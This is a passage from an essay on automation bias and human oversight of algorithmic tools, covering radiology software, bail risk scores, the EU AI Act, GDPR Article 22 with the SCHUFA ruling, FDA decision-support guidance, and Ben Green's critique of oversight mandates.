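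In an earlier experiment on treatment advice, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*) had 2,000 American adults read about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation and whose patient was then harmed. If the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. If it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care gave the doctor no similar protection.

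That second result is surprising because Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued in 2019 that American malpractice law encourages doctors to follow standard practice whatever an AI recommends. Lawyers may be right about the rule, but jurors may give the AI's advice more weight than the rule implies.

### When accepting the advice is safer for the operator

These judgments could change how the radiologist treats a doubtful box. Suppose she thinks that it has a probability *p* of marking a real tumour. If *R* is the cost to her of rejecting a real finding and *A* is the cost to her of accepting a false one, accepting is the safer choice for her when

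*p* > *A* ÷ (*A* + *R*)

Suppose a missed tumour does three times as much harm to patients as an unnecessary biopsy. Patients are then best off if the radiologist accepts every box that has more than a 25% chance of marking a real tumour. But if rejecting a real finding would harm her nine times as much as accepting a false one, she protects herself by accepting every box above 10%, and more healthy patients have biopsies.

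Punishing a missed tumour more severely than an unnecessary biopsy is reasonable, because the missed tumour usually does more harm. The penalties cause overreliance only when they are more unequal than the harms. In the flight-simulation experiment, students held accountable for accuracy made fewer errors, but they had no reason to expect more blame for one kind of error than for the other.

The jury experiment gives the radiologist a reason to defer to the software when it draws a box, but much less reason to rely on it when it doesn't. Most mock jurors still hold her responsible if she misses a tumour that the software didn't mark. Fear of a lawsuit might therefore lead her to accept too many boxes and also to keep searching the rest of the scan. The experiment did not test this prediction, because no one in it had to read scans under threat of a lawsuit.

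### Judges and risk scores

Judges who set bail face a similar imbalance. If a judge releases a defendant who then commits a violent crime, the public may find out and blame the judge, but nobody can see the mistake when a judge jails someone who would have stayed out of trouble.

A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a score predicting the risk that a defendant would miss court or commit another offence. It also recommended release without a cash payment for people with low or moderate scores. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, the economist Alex Albright separated the effect of the recommendation from that of the information in the score by comparing cases with and without a recommendation to the judge. In borderline cases, recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by about 40%.

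Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a released defendant committed a crime, the judge could point out that the official system had recommended release. Judges may therefore follow a recommendation without trusting it more than their own judgment. But Albright could not observe the judges' motives, and they may also have followed the recommendation because it was the easiest option or because they thought it expressed what the legislature wanted.

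Protection from blame does not always lead operators to defer to a system. Megan Stevenson found in 2018 that the Kentucky law increased releases only slightly, and that the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. In an earlier paper, Albright found that judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers led by Kosuke Imai randomly chose which cases came with a risk assessment, and found that the assessments made little overall difference to the decisions.

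More overrides would not necessarily improve bail decisions either. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. A court that praised independence in general would encourage the judges who do worse as well as those who do better.

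### The EU AI Act and automation bias

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in mentioning automation bias by name. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, welfare and policing. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, notes that these systems also include diagnostic AI.

The company that supplies the system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The design must let them understand the system's limits, interpret its output, reject or reverse that output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias. The organisation that uses the system has separate duties under Article 26. It must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, support them, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

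A supplier would show compliance through technical documents, instructions and a formal assessment, which it can often carry out itself. For the radiologist's software, its evidence might include tests of the override controls and a clear explanation of where the software performs badly. Her hospital would need evidence that she had suitable training and the authority to reject a box. The hospital would find it hard to show that she had proper support if her schedule left only a few seconds for each scan. Breaking these duties can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

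The duty concerning automation bias requires only awareness of the bias, so a supplier does not have to show that overseers resist it. In Skitka's experiment, students who had learned about errors caused by this bias still followed many of the wrong directives. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise the law for placing this duty on the supplier, even though the bias depends partly on conditions in the user's workplace. They propose holding both supplier and user accountable through technical standards based on current research.

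The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for some police and border work. This is closer to the independent second opinion described earlier than to having two people watch the same screen.

These duties do not yet apply. An amendment in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

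Even then, the Act will not settle who pays an injured patient because, as Gitau points out, it leaves open how responsibility divides between the clinician, the developer and the institution. A separate EU directive, which covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so a manufacturer can be liable for a defect without having been careless. A patient would still have to show that the software was defective, which is difficult if it made one of the occasional errors that everyone expected.

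### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can make such decisions only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

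Under guidance from Europe's data-protection authorities, an organisation cannot avoid these duties by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar test in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. It found that Uber's human review was not much more than symbolic.

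In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union decided a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The company argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant could have been unable to find out how the score was calculated, because SCHUFA would not have had to explain it and the bank would not have known.

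The supplier of a score may have to answer for it even though someone else formally decides. To stay outside Article 22 of the GDPR, the supplier would need its customers to treat the score as one consideration among several, and their staff to sometimes reach a different result for good reasons. The court did not specify how much reliance is too much. If a loan officer had little influence on the outcome, that might be useful evidence of too much reliance, but not proof. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover.

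### The FDA's test for clinical software

In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify, the software must display or analyse medical information and make recommendations to a health professional. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, without having to rely primarily on the software.

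The radiologist's software fails this test because it analyses images, so its maker must meet the FDA's requirements for devices, usually by obtaining clearance or approval before selling it. A program that reads a patient's notes and lists possible treatments could qualify for the exemption. Under the FDA's guidance, its maker should explain in plain language how the program works, what data its developers used and how well it performed in tests. The program should also show the doctor which facts about the patient it used and which were missing.

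The FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support software in January 2026. The agency had previously treated software that gave a single recommendation as a medical device. It no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The FDA is still cautious about urgent decisions, because a doctor may have no time to review the reasons for a recommendation.

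These conditions apply to what the maker intends the software to do and what it lets doctors see. The FDA does not regulate how doctors practise medicine, so a product can qualify even if doctors accept every recommendation without opening the explanation. If a patient sues, state malpractice law determines whether the doctor acted with reasonable care. The maker can comply with the guidance while the doctor bears the consequences of a design that makes checking possible but slow.

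### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green argues that laws requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials could depart from an algorithm's advice, and some required human involvement to be "meaningful". He found little evidence that people could do what any of these policies expected of them.

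Green also objects that oversight legitimises flawed tools. Suppose a welfare office wants to buy a program that often wrongly flags people for fraud. Officials might reject it if it acted alone. The purchase looks safe if a caseworker reviews each flagged case, although she may catch few of the errors. If the press later discovers the wrongful accusations, the office and the supplier can both point out that she was supposed to stop them. Elish describes how an operator ends up with the blame after an accident, whereas Green argues that policies can set this up in advance.

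*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) raises a similar concern about current American policy and warns that oversight can become "procedural theater". *Shaping Our Tools* (2020) also describes how technology can reduce professionals' control while leaving them to take the blame.

Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the case, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead. The welfare office might test its caseworkers on old claims with known answers, much as airports test their screeners. If the caseworkers caught too few false accusations, the office could not use their presence to justify the program.

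One reply is that delay also harms people, because officials make bad decisions without algorithms. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated in 2018 that an algorithm could reduce crime by people awaiting trial by up to 25% without jailing more of them, or jail up to 42% fewer people without increasing crime. But they simulated decisions that followed the algorithm, while actual judges override recommendations, often badly. The estimate therefore does not measure what a court would gain by adding the algorithm to its existing process. Green's tests would measure that, and an agency could run them on a small scale while its current process continued.

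Another reply is that people in the process do more than catch errors. Crootof and colleagues list other roles, such as slowing a process down, treating those affected with dignity and giving them a person to deal with. A caseworker who catches few mistakes might still listen to a claimant and explain how to appeal. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to specify which of these roles a person should fill and to regulate the person and the machine as one system. This answers the claim that human involvement is useless, but Green's objection still applies wherever an agency relies on a person to make an unreliable tool safe.

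Proof before use also cannot predict everything, because caseworkers who are alert during a trial may be careless a year later, or the program may change. Spatola recommends testing whether users still notice failures after repeated exposure and monitoring overreliance during use. *Shaping Our Tools* recommends making systems contestable, so that professionals and the people affected can challenge an output and improve the system. But this also relies on somebody noticing that something is wrong, and a claimant who has lost her income may have little time or money for a challenge.

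Green's proposal concerns governments, but a hospital could apply it before buying scan software. The hospital would test its own radiologists in a similar way, at their normal pace, and its board would sign a statement accepting the remaining error rate. If a radiologist later missed a tumour under those conditions, an investigator could compare her performance with what the board had accepted. The board would have to answer for errors its test had predicted, though she would still be responsible for any carelessness.
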